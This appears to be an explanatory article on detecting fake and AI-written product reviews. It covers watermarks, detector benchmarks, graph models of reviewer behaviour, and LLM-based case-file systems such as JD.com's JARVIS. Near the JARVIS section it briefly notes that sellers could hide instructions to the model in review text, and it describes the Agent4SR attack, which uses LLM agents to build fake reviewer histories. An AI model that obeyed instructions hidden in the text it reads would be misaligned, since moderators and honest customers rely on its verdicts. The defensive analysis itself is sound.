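A watermark is a pattern that the company running a chatbot adds to the text as the model writes it. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each step. The program slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many of a review's n tokens are green. If the count is g,

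z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short reviews. Unmarked text is about half green, so its z is near 0. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a typical 45-token review has a z of 2.7 and a typical 450-token review has a z of 8.5. A threshold of 2.7 would wrongly flag about four in a thousand unmarked reviews and miss around half of the marked 45-token reviews.

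The bigger difficulty is that a review site depends on the company that runs the generator to add the watermark. That company has to change how its model picks tokens, keep the key secret and give the site a way to check for the pattern. Sellers can avoid the check by using a company that doesn't take part or by running an open model on their own computers. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left watermarks out of a large comparison of detectors because commercial models are generally closed to outsiders. A working watermark also marks the reviews of honest customers who asked the same chatbot for help with spelling.

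### Recent results

Wu and colleagues compared 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages. The human texts, all from before 2022, were academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia entries, marketing copy and general web pages. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max produced the machine-written ones. The benchmark contains no customer reviews, but it shows how the statistical tests compare with a trained classifier, the fine-tuned multilingual model mDeBERTa.

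| Detector | Familiar kinds of text, best threshold | Familiar kinds of text, threshold set for 1% false positives | Unfamiliar kinds of text, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 66.9% | 38.1% | 64.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 42.4% | 53.7% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned mDeBERTa | 99.96% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The figures are F1 scores averaged over both classes, and a detector that always gives the same answer scores about 33%. Average log-probability scores barely above that when false positives are limited to 1%. But each statistical test used one threshold for eight languages and six kinds of writing, and would probably do better with a threshold tuned to one site. The tests' scores also fell very little on unfamiliar subjects, though they were lower to begin with. Even mDeBERTa did better on longer texts, scoring 96% at 64 tokens and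 nearly 100% at 512. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of every detector in the table.

Binoculars' accuracy on actual reviews has ranged from good to very poor, depending on the dataset. Agrahari and colleagues found that it was 89% accurate on their own collection, DetectAIRev, but only 50 to 51% accurate on older sets of product, restaurant and hotel reviews. Its F1 for machine-written text on those older sets was about 0.67, which is what a detector gets by labelling everything machine-written. However, the F1 scores for human reviews in the same table are too high for Binoculars to have done that, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the results.

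The most useful test for a shop comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, and had GPT-4.1, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. They then tested three commercial detectors and an old open detector, a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2's output. The results for the Amazon reviews are below, with ranges where the share of machine-written reviews missed varied by generator.

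| Detector | All lengths: human reviews flagged | All lengths: machine-written reviews missed | Under 50 words: human reviews flagged | Under 50 words: machine-written reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Originality.AI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | Not scored | Not scored |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 30.6% | 25.5–51% | 29.5% | 13.4–41.8% |

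Originality.AI rejected some of the short texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test. Pangram's results there are much better than would be possible with the 0.2 gap in the worked example. They are also better than the company used to promise, since an older Pangram page gives 75 words as the shortest text its detector can handle.

Results would probably be worse on a live site. The percentages for short reviews seem to come from only 67 Amazon reviews. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds using the same texts they tested on, and Pangram's best threshold for Amazon reviews was 0.008 out of 1. A site that flagged only reviews scoring at least 0.5 would have fewer false alarms but miss more machine-written reviews.

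The machine-written reviews were probably easy to spot as well. The prompt asked for clear, human-like writing on a topic, and the results averaged a reading level between US school grades 10 and 14, compared with grade 7 for the customers' reviews. One published example of a short machine-written text is a chatbot's refusal to write the requested text. The deliberately careless reviews that Meng and colleagues used would be a harder test.

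### How many reviews are machine-written

Many of the estimates come from companies that sell detectors. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran the Pangram detector on 30,000 reviews from the first pages of 500 best-selling products. Spero is the chief executive of Pangram, which has an interest in the result. The detector flagged 909 reviews (3%) as machine-written with high confidence. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the reviews it attributed to people.

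When the true share is this small, false alarms can make up a good part of the total. If a detector flags a share F of all reviews, catches a share r of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then

true share = (F − f) / (r − f)

Suppose r is 99%. With no false positives, Spero's figure stays at 3%. With the 0.5% false positive rate that Jabarian and Imas measured for Amazon reviews, the true share falls to 2.6%, and with the 1.9% they measured for short ones, to 1.2%. Spero counted only high-confidence verdicts, so the real correction is probably smaller. Reviews that a seller had disguised well would raise the true share.

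A better check is to run the same detector on text from before chatbots were common. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) did this for web pages, using a detector called Open Pangram. The detector flagged 10% of a sample of English-language pages from July 2026 and about 1% of .com pages from 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. A shop could measure its own baseline by running its detector on old reviews. Spero's article doesn't report a baseline.

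Test results can depend more on the choice of detector than on the text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, tested three detectors on collections of sentences from scientific papers, each with a known share of machine writing. Almost regardless of that share, one detector labeled nearly all the sentences machine-written, and another, Fast-DetectGPT, labeled only a small portion that way.

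First pages aren't typical of Amazon either. Spero told ABC News in 2024 that some machine-written reviews had risen to the top of the listings, so a sample taken there may overstate their share. Still, 3% is about the share that the Transparency Company had attributed to AI, using a different detector on reviews of different businesses.

Spero found that 93% of the flagged reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" mark and concludes that shoppers can't rely on it. That is true, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the reviews were fake, because both paid and honest buyers get the mark. Spero also calls AI-generated reviews illegal under US federal law. ABC News describes the Federal Trade Commission's ban more narrowly, as covering the buying and selling of fake reviews.

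Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, tried to find the effects of machine writing without using a detector. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared verified with unverified reviews just before and after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. In the week after such an event, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Most of the effect came from new models rather than lower prices.

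They suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. But an angry customer can also use a new model to help write a complaint, and the ratings don't show which of the two is responsible. The method measures only the change around each event, and Lerman and colleagues say it can't give the overall share of machine-written reviews on the site.

### Customers who polish a real review

Some of the reviews that detectors flag are by real customers who used a chatbot to improve the wording. *PRISM* (Tran, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Dayton, presents a classifier that uses a review's text and images to separate these "AI-polished" reviews from genuine human ones. Tran regards polished reviews as misleading because AI can make an experience sound more enthusiastic than it was and can alter the photographs.

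That objection is fair when polishing changes the reviewer's opinion, but weak when it only corrects the grammar. A label that covers both kinds of edit will count honest reviews as inauthentic. Flagging a grammar-corrected review would be a mistake under the 2024 rules of Amazon and Trustpilot, but not under Yelp's stricter rule.

Readers may prefer Yelp's rule. In a survey of more than 2,350 people who use reviews, 88% opposed AI-generated ones (BestLyfe Group, *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows*, 2026). However, Yelp commissioned the survey, and people who object to AI-generated reviews may not object to reviews that AI has only corrected.

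Detectors can flag human writing that a language model has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a language model refined the abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither flagged any of the originals. Abstracts are formal and longer than most reviews, so the rates for edited customer reviews could be quite different.

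Some detectors have a category between human and machine writing, but its boundary depends on how it is defined. According to Desai and colleagues, Pangram estimates the amount of editing from how many word sequences have changed, and labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount. In their own benchmark, Desai and colleagues classify any text that has been through a language model as machine-written, including a set in which the typical edit changed 2% of the words.

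The middle category, "mixed", is also less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false positives became much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

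In the three-way version of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested how well detectors could separate human, polished and fully machine-written text. The mDeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 97% on familiar kinds of text and 79% on unfamiliar ones. On texts of 64 tokens, longer than the average review in Meng and colleagues' sample, its F1 was 66%. One model, Qwen-Max, did all the polishing, so the classifier might do even worse on a site whose customers use many chatbots.

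### People writing in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to the thesis, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that they rarely flagged native speakers' texts. The likely cause was the essays' low perplexity, meaning that their wording was easy to predict. People with a limited vocabulary use common words in simple sentences, and a test based on probability treats that as a sign of machine writing.

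The detectors of 2023 are now out of date, and the size of the bias is disputed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts a reply from Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools. Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This may reassure a university, but nearly all customer reviews are shorter than that.

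*Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that non-native writers may get higher scores because of their subject, their field's conventions or their personal habits, rather than their English. It therefore compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts, so that the English changes while the author and content stay the same.

Current commercial detectors flag so few human texts overall that the bias against non-native English writers must be much smaller than in 2023, at least for long texts. The bias is hard to judge for short reviews because Jabarian and Imas did not report results by the writer's first language. A false positive rate of 1.9% could be an average of 1% for nine-tenths of customers and 10% for the rest. Agrahari and colleagues' classifier attributed some misspelt and ungrammatical reviews to a machine, which suggests that unusual English can cause errors even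 when it isn't predictable.

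## Adding the reviewer's behaviour

A review site can check more than the words of a review. It records what else the account has posted, when, and with how many stars. It may also record whether the reviewer bought the product and which internet address the review came from. These records can help identify a paid buyer who writes exactly like a satisfied customer. When a star rating comes without any text, they are the only evidence available.

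### Why posting patterns carry information

Language models can write fake reviews almost for free, but a seller still needs accounts to post them from. Accounts with a believable history are scarce, so the same ones appear on many sellers' pages.

A rough calculation shows how strong this signal can be. Suppose two sellers each buy 100 reviews from people picked at random from a pool of N willing reviewers. The average number of people who review both products is

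shared reviewers = 100 × 100 / N

If two products each buy 100 reviews from the same pool of 10,000 people, they will have one reviewer in common on average, assuming reviewers are chosen at random. On the same assumption, two honest products with 100 reviews each and 10 million potential customers will have an average of 0.001 reviewers in common. Real shoppers don't choose at random, and someone who buys a kettle may well buy the matching toaster, so honest products overlap more than this. The difference can still be large enough to be useful.

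The timing of reviews also helps to identify fakes. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* cites research which found that several fake reviewers often review the same set of products within a short period, which is called "co-bursting". Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) describes a detector that checks for many reviews arriving at once or from the same internet address. Its two best models caught more than 97% of the fakes in a test, but a language model had written all of them, so the test measured how well the models recognise machine writing.

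A reviewer's behaviour doesn't show whether they have used the product. A burst of reviews may come from a hundred honest buyers who all bought it in a sale the week before. A restaurant owner who praises his own restaurant once, from an old account, leaves hardly any pattern to detect.

### Building a review graph

A review graph turns these patterns into something a program can learn from. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings and Graph*, built a detector called FraudSquad on a graph in which every review is a point, or node. A link, or edge, joins two reviews if

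- the same account wrote both,
- both give the same product the same number of stars, or
- both are about the same product and date from the same month.

Two five-star reviews of the same kettle, both posted in March, are linked by rating and by month. If one of the reviewers also gave a phone case five stars, a third kind of link, the shared reviewer, connects the kettle review to the phone case review, which is in turn linked to every other five-star review of the phone case.

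The number of links grows quickly with the number of reviews. A product with k five-star reviews has k(k − 1)/2 links between them, which is 45 for ten reviews and 499,500 for a thousand. One of the Amazon graphs that Liu and colleagues used has 89,186 reviews and more than 4.1 million links. Nearly all the reviews in it count as genuine, so a link is not suspicious in itself, and the detector has to learn which combinations of links and texts are suspicious.

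Other graphs use different nodes and links. In one Amazon graph described in *Let Relations Speak* (2026), the nodes are users, and a link joins two users who reviewed the same product or whose reviews are among the top 5% for similarity of wording.

### How FraudSquad scores one review

The paid buyer's review from the grid at the start reads, "LOVE this kettle!! Use it every morning for my tea and my husband is obsessed too." FraudSquad processes it in five steps.

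1. BERT, whose weights stay fixed, turns the text into an embedding X.
2. The program adds what it knows about the label. A second list of numbers, Z, stands for "normal", "fraud" or "unknown", and here it is "unknown". During training, the program also hides the labels of the reviews it is currently learning from, so that the network can't copy the answer.
3. The network compares the review with every review linked to it and takes a weighted average of their information.
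4. A gate decides how much of that average to mix with the review's own information.
5. After a second round of steps 3 and 4, a small classifier turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

Step 2 combines the two lists as

H = X + PReLU(Xβ₁ + Zβ₂)β₃

where each β is a table of learned weights. PReLU is a simple function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a learned constant.

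The comparison in step 3 is called attention. From each review's H, the network computes a query Q, a key K and a value V, which are three further lists of numbers. The weight that review i gives to a linked review j is

α_ij = exp(Q_i · K_j) / Σ_k exp(Q_i · K_k)

where k runs over all the reviews linked to i. The weights add up to 1, and the information from the neighbours is

M_i = Σ_j α_ij V_j

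Suppose the kettle review has three neighbours: a known fake by the same account about a phone case, a five-star kettle review from the same week, and a detailed five-star kettle review from the previous autumn. If the products Q · K are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each V is a long list of numbers, but if it were a single suspicion score, say 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, M would be 0.75.

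In step 4, the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from M and from O, a transformed version of the review's own H:

g = sigmoid([O, M, O − M]β₄)

output = gO + (1 − g)M

Sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z), which also produces a classifier's final score. If the review's text looks harmless, with O at 0.2, and the gate is 0.3, the output is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If we leave out the second round and assume that the final classifier computes sigmoid(5 × output − 2), the review scores 0.72, compared with 0.27 on its text alone.

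The real network runs three sets of attention weights in parallel. Its second round lets information travel two links, so the kettle review's score can also depend on other reviews of the phone case. The same mechanism can harm an honest customer who has suspicious neighbours.

### Near-perfect on simulated spam, weak on Yelp

Liu and colleagues tested FraudSquad on three sets of Amazon reviews to which they had added machine-written fakes, and on two sets of older fakes written by people. They flagged a fixed share of each set, starting with the highest scores, instead of choosing a threshold.

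| Dataset | Share fake | Share flagged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fakes by Qwen2 | 2.8% | 3% | 0.9998 | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| Amazon, fakes by Llama 3 | 2.8% | 3% | 0.9994 | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Amazon, fakes by a small DeepSeek model | 2.8% | 3% | 0.9993 | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Yelp hotels | 13.3% | 15% | 0.70 | 33.7% | 38.0% |
| Chinese question-and-answer site | 34.2% | 30% | 0.994 | 99.9% | 87.7% |

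The fixed shares limit how high some of these figures can be. If 2.8% of reviews are fake and the detector flags 3%, its precision can't exceed about 93%, so FraudSquad was close to the maximum on the Amazon sets. On the Chinese site, where manipulated answers came from large crowdsourcing campaigns, the highest possible recall was 87.7%.

No such ceiling explains the Yelp result. FraudSquad flagged about 790 of the 5,270 test reviews, and Yelp had filtered about 266 of those. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 105. The seven other detectors that Liu and colleagues tried did even worse, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.61.

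Part of the difference comes from how the researchers simulated the spam. They picked 500 products with low ratings and few reviews, and had each language model write five positive reviews per product. They then assigned the reviews to existing accounts, favouring the most active, as if a spammer had hijacked those accounts. Each account posted two five-star fakes at random times within five days of the product's first real review.

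Using busy accounts makes detection harder, since most of their links lead to genuine reviews, but the rest of the procedure makes it easier. Five fakes on one product all share a star rating and nearly always a month, so each is usually linked to the others in two ways. On a page with few reviews and a poor average, a group of five-star reviews from the first week stands out. Fakes would be much harder to detect if a spammer spread them over half a year or bought them for a popular product.

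The generated fakes were also easy to detect from their text. All those in a set came from one model and one prompt, so the fakes in the training data resembled those in the test data. A simple neural network given only the words had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 on the three Amazon sets, but 0.56 on Yelp. Adding the graph to the text improved detection on all five datasets, most of all on the two with fakes written by people.

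The simulation also treats every original Amazon review as genuine. If paid buyers wrote any of them, a detector that flagged those reviews would be correct, but the flags would count as false positives and lower its measured precision.

The Yelp labels come from the site's own filter, so a low score may reflect the filter's mistakes as well as the detector's. Liu and colleagues also trained FraudSquad on only 1% of each Amazon and Yelp set, to imitate a site with few labels. That left about 58 reviews for Yelp, of which perhaps eight were filtered, compared with about 890 reviews and 25 fakes for each Amazon set.

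Graph models do much better on Yelp when they have more labels. In *Evi-VN*, Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026) trained models on 60% of 608,458 Yelp reviews, about 365,000. They gave every model the same 25 statistics about reviews, reviewers and businesses. A network that judged each review separately had an AUC of 0.79. Of twelve networks that also used the links, eleven scored between 0.87 and 0.94, and one failed with 0.51. The labels still came from Yelp's filter, which may itself use behaviour and so favour behavioural models.

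Tao and colleagues also asked LLMs to judge the reviews that a separate model expected the graph networks to get wrong. The prompt contained each review's text and a written summary of the reviewer's history, any bursts of posting and the neighbouring reviews. On their own, the scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an AUC of 0.52 and those from Qwen-Plus 0.49. These figures understate the LLMs' ability, because every review they didn't judge counted as a neutral 0.5.

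Combining DeepSeek's scores with the graph networks raised the average AUC from 0.87 to 0.94. Only about a fifth of that gain came from the LLM's judgement of particular reviews, since the AUC fell by just 0.0135 when Tao and colleagues shuffled the LLM's scores among the difficult reviews. The rest must have come from other parts of the system, such as the step that identifies difficult reviews.

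### Products known to have bought reviews

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues avoided relying on a filter's labels by returning to the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants took a random sample of the products on offer each week, about 1,500 in all. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same search results.

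Their graph has products as nodes, and a link means that two products have reviewers in common. From it they computed four measures for each product. The most useful was the clustering coefficient. If a product has links to k others, and e links exist among those k, then

clustering coefficient = 2e / (k(k − 1))

If a kettle shares reviewers with four other products, there are six possible pairs among those four. If five of the six pairs also share reviewers, the kettle's clustering coefficient is 0.83, which suggests that one group of people is reviewing all the products.

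The second most useful measure was eigenvector centrality, which is high for a product whose neighbours also have high centrality:

x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j A_ij x_j

Here A_ij records the link between products i and j, and λ is a constant that makes the equations consistent. A product linked to many isolated products scores low, while one in the middle of a dense cluster scores high.

The researchers trained classifiers on different kinds of evidence, using 80% of the products, and tested them on the rest.

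| Evidence | AUC | Review buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four network measures | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| The two best network measures | 0.879 | 78.7% | 16.8% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

A classifier using two numbers per product thus did slightly better than one using the weights of a thousand words. But with only about 840 products in the test, the gap between the network measures and the metadata could be due to chance. The word-based classifier was also better than its low catch rate suggests, because it flagged fewer than half as many comparison products as the network classifier. A different threshold would have caught more buyers but raised more false alarms.

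The text-based approach was also at a disadvantage. He et al. joined all of a product's reviews into one document, which mixed honest reviews with bought ones, and they counted words instead of using a language model. Embeddings might have narrowed the gap.

A real site would need to use even the combined classifier carefully. If sellers bought reviews for one product in ten, only 44% of the products the classifier flagged would have bought reviews.

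He and colleagues argue that sellers will find this kind of evidence hard to fake. A seller can ask reviewers to vary their wording or wait a week, but can't easily find a new set of trusted accounts for every product. The argument is convincing as long as paid reviewers remain scarce. The pattern may be weaker for sellers outside these groups, because products sampled from the same groups are especially likely to share reviewers. Sellers of some comparison products may also have bought reviews elsewhere.

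The researchers then looked for clusters without using labels, in a catalogue of about 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews. A program sorted the products into 20 groups by their network measures and metadata. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. However, the researchers had identified these suspects with their earlier classifier, which relies heavily on the same network measures. The suspected buyers form compact groups, but nobody independently checked that they had bought reviews.

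### Campaigns run by LLM agents

An LLM agent can create a history for a fake account as well as a review. Agent4SR, an attack designed by researchers, invents a customer with particular tastes and writes 10 to 20 reviews of plausible products to match those tastes. It then gives the highest rating to the product being promoted. Such "shilling" is meant to make a shop's recommendation system show the product to more people.

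*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes a graph detector for these campaigns. It scores accounts instead of single reviews, and treats users, reviews and products as three types of node. Each type has separate weights, so the detector can learn, for example, to treat a link from a user to a review differently from a link between a review and a product.

Its main addition is time. The attention score for each link includes a term that depends on the time gap Δt, in days:

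φ(Δt) = w · [sin(ωΔt + ψ), cos(ωΔt + ψ)]

The network learns w, ω and ψ, so it can give more weight to whatever intervals are typical of a campaign. A second component converts each gap between an account's successive reviews, in seconds, to log(1 + gap). Ten minutes becomes 6.4 and thirty days becomes 14.8, which keeps long gaps from dominating short ones. The detector combines all this with RoBERTa embeddings of the reviews and product descriptions.

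TH-GNN averaged an F1 of 0.825 against Agent4SR across four datasets, compared with 0.716 for a text-based detector and 0.705 for one based on a simpler graph. In a separate test covering five kinds of attack, removing the timing components lowered F1 from 0.872 to 0.821, while removing the text lowered it to 0.839. Text mattered more against the LLM agents than against an older attack that produced only ratings.

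There are strong reasons to doubt these numbers. Swarup and colleagues report that the detector caught about 83% of Agent4SR's accounts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine ones. They added between 0.5 and 5 fake accounts per hundred genuine ones. With one fake account per hundred genuine ones, those error rates imply a precision of 16% and an F1 of about 0.27. An F1 of 0.825 would require nearly one account in five to be fake, and the paper doesn't mention rebalancing the test.

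For every detector and every attack, the false positive rates are also identical to three decimal places across all four datasets, which range from film ratings to restaurant reviews. Real experiments are very unlikely to produce such a match. One dataset, MovieLens, has no review text at all, yet the text-based detector scored 0.714 on it. Using timing to detect coordinated agents is sensible, but this paper is poor evidence of how well it works.

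### Text compared with behaviour

Behaviour's apparent advantage over text depends partly on how a study labels accounts as suspicious. Suppose a researcher labels every account that posts more than five reviews in a day as suspicious. A program that counts reviews per day will then have a perfect AUC, even if all the accounts are honest.

The Amazon products from the Facebook groups avoid this problem, because their labels didn't come from posting patterns. For these products, the network measures scored only 0.03 higher in AUC than the review text, and all the evidence together did clearly better than either. But that study classified products, so its text classifier could use the words of many reviews at once. A single short review contains much less text, so behaviour may well have a larger advantage when a site has to judge one review or one account.

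### New products and new accounts

Behavioural evidence takes time to build up. A kettle that went on sale yesterday may have five reviews from five accounts that have never reviewed anything else. The graph links each account only to the kettle, so it looks the same whether the reviewers are the first buyers or the seller's relatives.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* that while a product is new, a group of fake reviewers can dominate its page and mislead both customers and later detectors. Groups can also stagger their posts to avoid a burst. The researchers' detector updates the graph over time and gives more weight to accounts with repetitive connections, such as those that keep reviewing the same few products. It was up to 89.8% accurate on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

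Neither test fully reproduces the problem of a new product. The Xiaohongshu data treat videos as products and the people who liked or commented on them as reviewers. For the Amazon data, Zhang and colleagues removed every product and every reviewer with fewer than three reviews, because they thought fake groups were less likely to be involved. This filter would exclude the kettle while it had only one or two reviews, and any customer who had reviewed only a kettle.

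## Models that weigh retrieved evidence

A graph network gives moderators a score without reasons they can check, and an LLM that reads a single review has little evidence to work with. Some newer systems combine the two approaches. A program searches the site's records for anything connected with a suspicious review and puts what it finds into a prompt for an LLM, which judges all the evidence together. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation because the model generates its answer from retrieved documents.

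### How JARVIS builds a case file

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. The system uses existing models unchanged, so JD.com doesn't have to train it on labelled reviews.

JARVIS starts by looking for reviews that resemble the suspicious one. It gives each candidate a score:

similarity = λ cos(e₀, eᵢ) + (1 − λ) w(t₀, tᵢ)

Here e₀ and eᵢ are the embeddings of the suspicious review and the candidate, each computed from the text and any photograph together. The function w measures how much the two texts, t₀ and tᵢ, share distinctive words. Before this comparison, another model adds a description of any photograph to the review's text, so that a reused photograph can also produce a match. Lu and colleagues weight the two measures equally (λ = 0.5) and keep the 25 candidates with the highest scores.

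Each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Embeddings can still match a review after a seller changes "boils fast" to "heats in no time", but they are worse at recognising the jargon of a particular type of promotion, where matching exact words helps. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1 and the overall score is their average. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 and a word score of 0.2 scores 0.55, while a review that repeats an odd slogan might have 0.5 and 0.8, and score 0.65. An ordinary review of the same kettle, with 0.5 and 0.3, scores only 0.40.

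The search covers the past 30 days. That is still more than 45 million reviews, since JD.com adds over 1.5 million a day.

Next, JARVIS follows links from these reviews to accounts, devices, internet addresses and products, and from there to other reviews posted at about the same time. This produces a small review graph around one case, showing which reviews are similar, who posted them and from where, and which accounts have logged in on the same device.

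Finally, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the file. It is prompted to act as a senior fraud auditor and consider whether the shared accounts and devices suggest collusion, and whether the retrieved reviews are unnaturally alike in style. The model returns a chain of evidence, a risk level with a score, and a verdict. JD.com acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to human checkers, along with the evidence.

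In a hypothetical case, the file on a positive kettle review might show that the reviewer's account shares a phone with three others, and that all four praised the same two sellers within two weeks. A moderator can check each of these facts. If the file shows only that two accounts share a home internet connection, the accounts may belong to a married couple, and a person should decide.

### Results at JD.com

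Lu and colleagues compared JARVIS with five other detectors on 300,000 reviews from 15 product categories. JD.com's earlier system combined a fine-tuned BERT classifier with a graph model.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% |
| He and colleagues' network method | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Gambetti and Han's text detector | 91.6% | 64.8% |
| GAS, a graph network from 2019 | 91.7% | 69.2% |
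| JD.com's earlier system | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% |

For every 1,000 fakes in the test, the earlier system would miss 170 and wrongly flag about 41 genuine reviews. JARVIS would miss 99 and wrongly flag about 11.

FraudSquad may have done poorly partly because of how Lu and colleagues ran it. It has to learn from labelled reviews, but they list only the other three published detectors as trained on JD.com's data. To make the comparison more equal, they also replaced the embedding model in every method that used one, including the model FraudSquad was designed around.

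Lu and colleagues then removed parts of JARVIS to see which mattered. Leaving out the accounts, devices and other linked records lowered performance more than leaving out the reviews in the graph. Within the search, removing embeddings had the largest effect, sharply lowering both precision and recall, while removing photographs or word overlap mainly lowered recall.

Shared accounts and devices are important evidence for JARVIS, which suggests that it works best against operators who run many accounts from a few phones. A paid buyer recruited on Facebook uses her own phone, account and internet connection. The retrieved evidence might still show that she bought the same products as other suspicious reviewers, but this is a weaker sign of fraud.

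JD.com also compared the two systems in live use. JARVIS found 27% more fakes, and human checkers judged its precision to be 2.2% higher. In the offline test, its higher recall meant finding only about 9% more. If both systems faced the same number of fakes in live use, the earlier one caught at most 79% of them, even if JARVIS caught them all. The earlier system had caught 83% offline, so the offline test was probably easier than the real task.

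With JARVIS, checkers no longer have to gather the records themselves, and checking a case by hand took 75% less time. This may be its most useful result, since a site can have far more doubtful reviews than its staff can check. But a well-written argument against a reviewer could persuade checkers to look less carefully, and time saved that way would not benefit honest customers.

The model's analysis met JD.com's standard for adoption in 96.4% of cases. That standard requires both a correct verdict and a thorough, persuasive chain of evidence. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the people who judged the analyses reached their own verdicts before seeing the model's.

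### Gaps in the evidence for JARVIS

The largest gap is that Lu and colleagues do not explain how the 300,000 reviews were labeled as fake or genuine. If the labels came from past enforcement that relied on shared devices, the test would be circular, like tests on the Yelp filter's labels, and would exaggerate both JARVIS's accuracy and the importance of the linked records.

The JARVIS paper also doesn't report what share of the reviews were fake, so the 98.8% precision is hard to apply elsewhere. If half were fake, the false positive rate was about 1.1%. On a site where 2% of reviews are fake, the same error rates would give a precision of 63%, compared with 29% for the earlier system. JD.com partly avoids this problem by running JARVIS only when review statistics look abnormal or someone asks for a check, since fakes should be more common among those reviews than on the site as a whole.

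Other researchers can't check the results because the dataset isn't public. Its records of devices and internet addresses would be hard to publish without exposing customers.

Lu and colleagues also did not test JARVIS against sellers who know how it works. Such a seller could give each account its own phone, have a chatbot vary the wording, and wait more than 30 days before reusing a script. The system also reads text written by strangers, who could hide instructions to the model in a review.

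### Looking up similar Yelp reviews

The system built by Kostin and colleagues uses public data and a narrower range of evidence. It retrieves past reviews with similar wording, together with their labels, but has no data about accounts or devices.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier scores every review first. Its verdict stands if the score is below 0.3 or above 0.7. For scores in between, the program finds the 20 reviews with the closest embeddings in the large Yelp collection labelled by the site's own filter. It then gives Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, the following information:

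- the distance to the closest of these reviews,
- the share of the 20 labelled fake,
- the text of the three closest, and
- the classifier's score.

Llama makes the final decision and explains it. Kostin and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt without the retrieved evidence, so their results separate the effect of the LLM from that of the evidence.

Kostin and colleagues used three test sets. The first came from the same hotel and restaurant data as the classifier's training reviews, and 30% of its reviews were fake. The second was a separate set of hotel reviews, about 10% of them fake. Half of the third set were machine-written reviews of many kinds of products, so it tested how well machine writing could be detected. For the second and third sets, they trained the classifier for five more passes on some of the labelled reviews from the new source, then tested it on the rest.

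| Test set | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar reviews, 30% fake | Classifier alone | 68.6% | 68.8% | 0.69 |
| | With Llama, no evidence | 73.3% | 63.9% | 0.68 |
| | With Llama and evidence | 74.2% | 62.7% | 0.68 |
| Hotels, about 10% fake | Classifier alone | 21.3% | 61.4% | 0.32 |
| | With Llama, no evidence | 19.8% | 31.8% | 0.24 |
| | With Llama and evidence | 35.2% | 33.3% | 0.34 |
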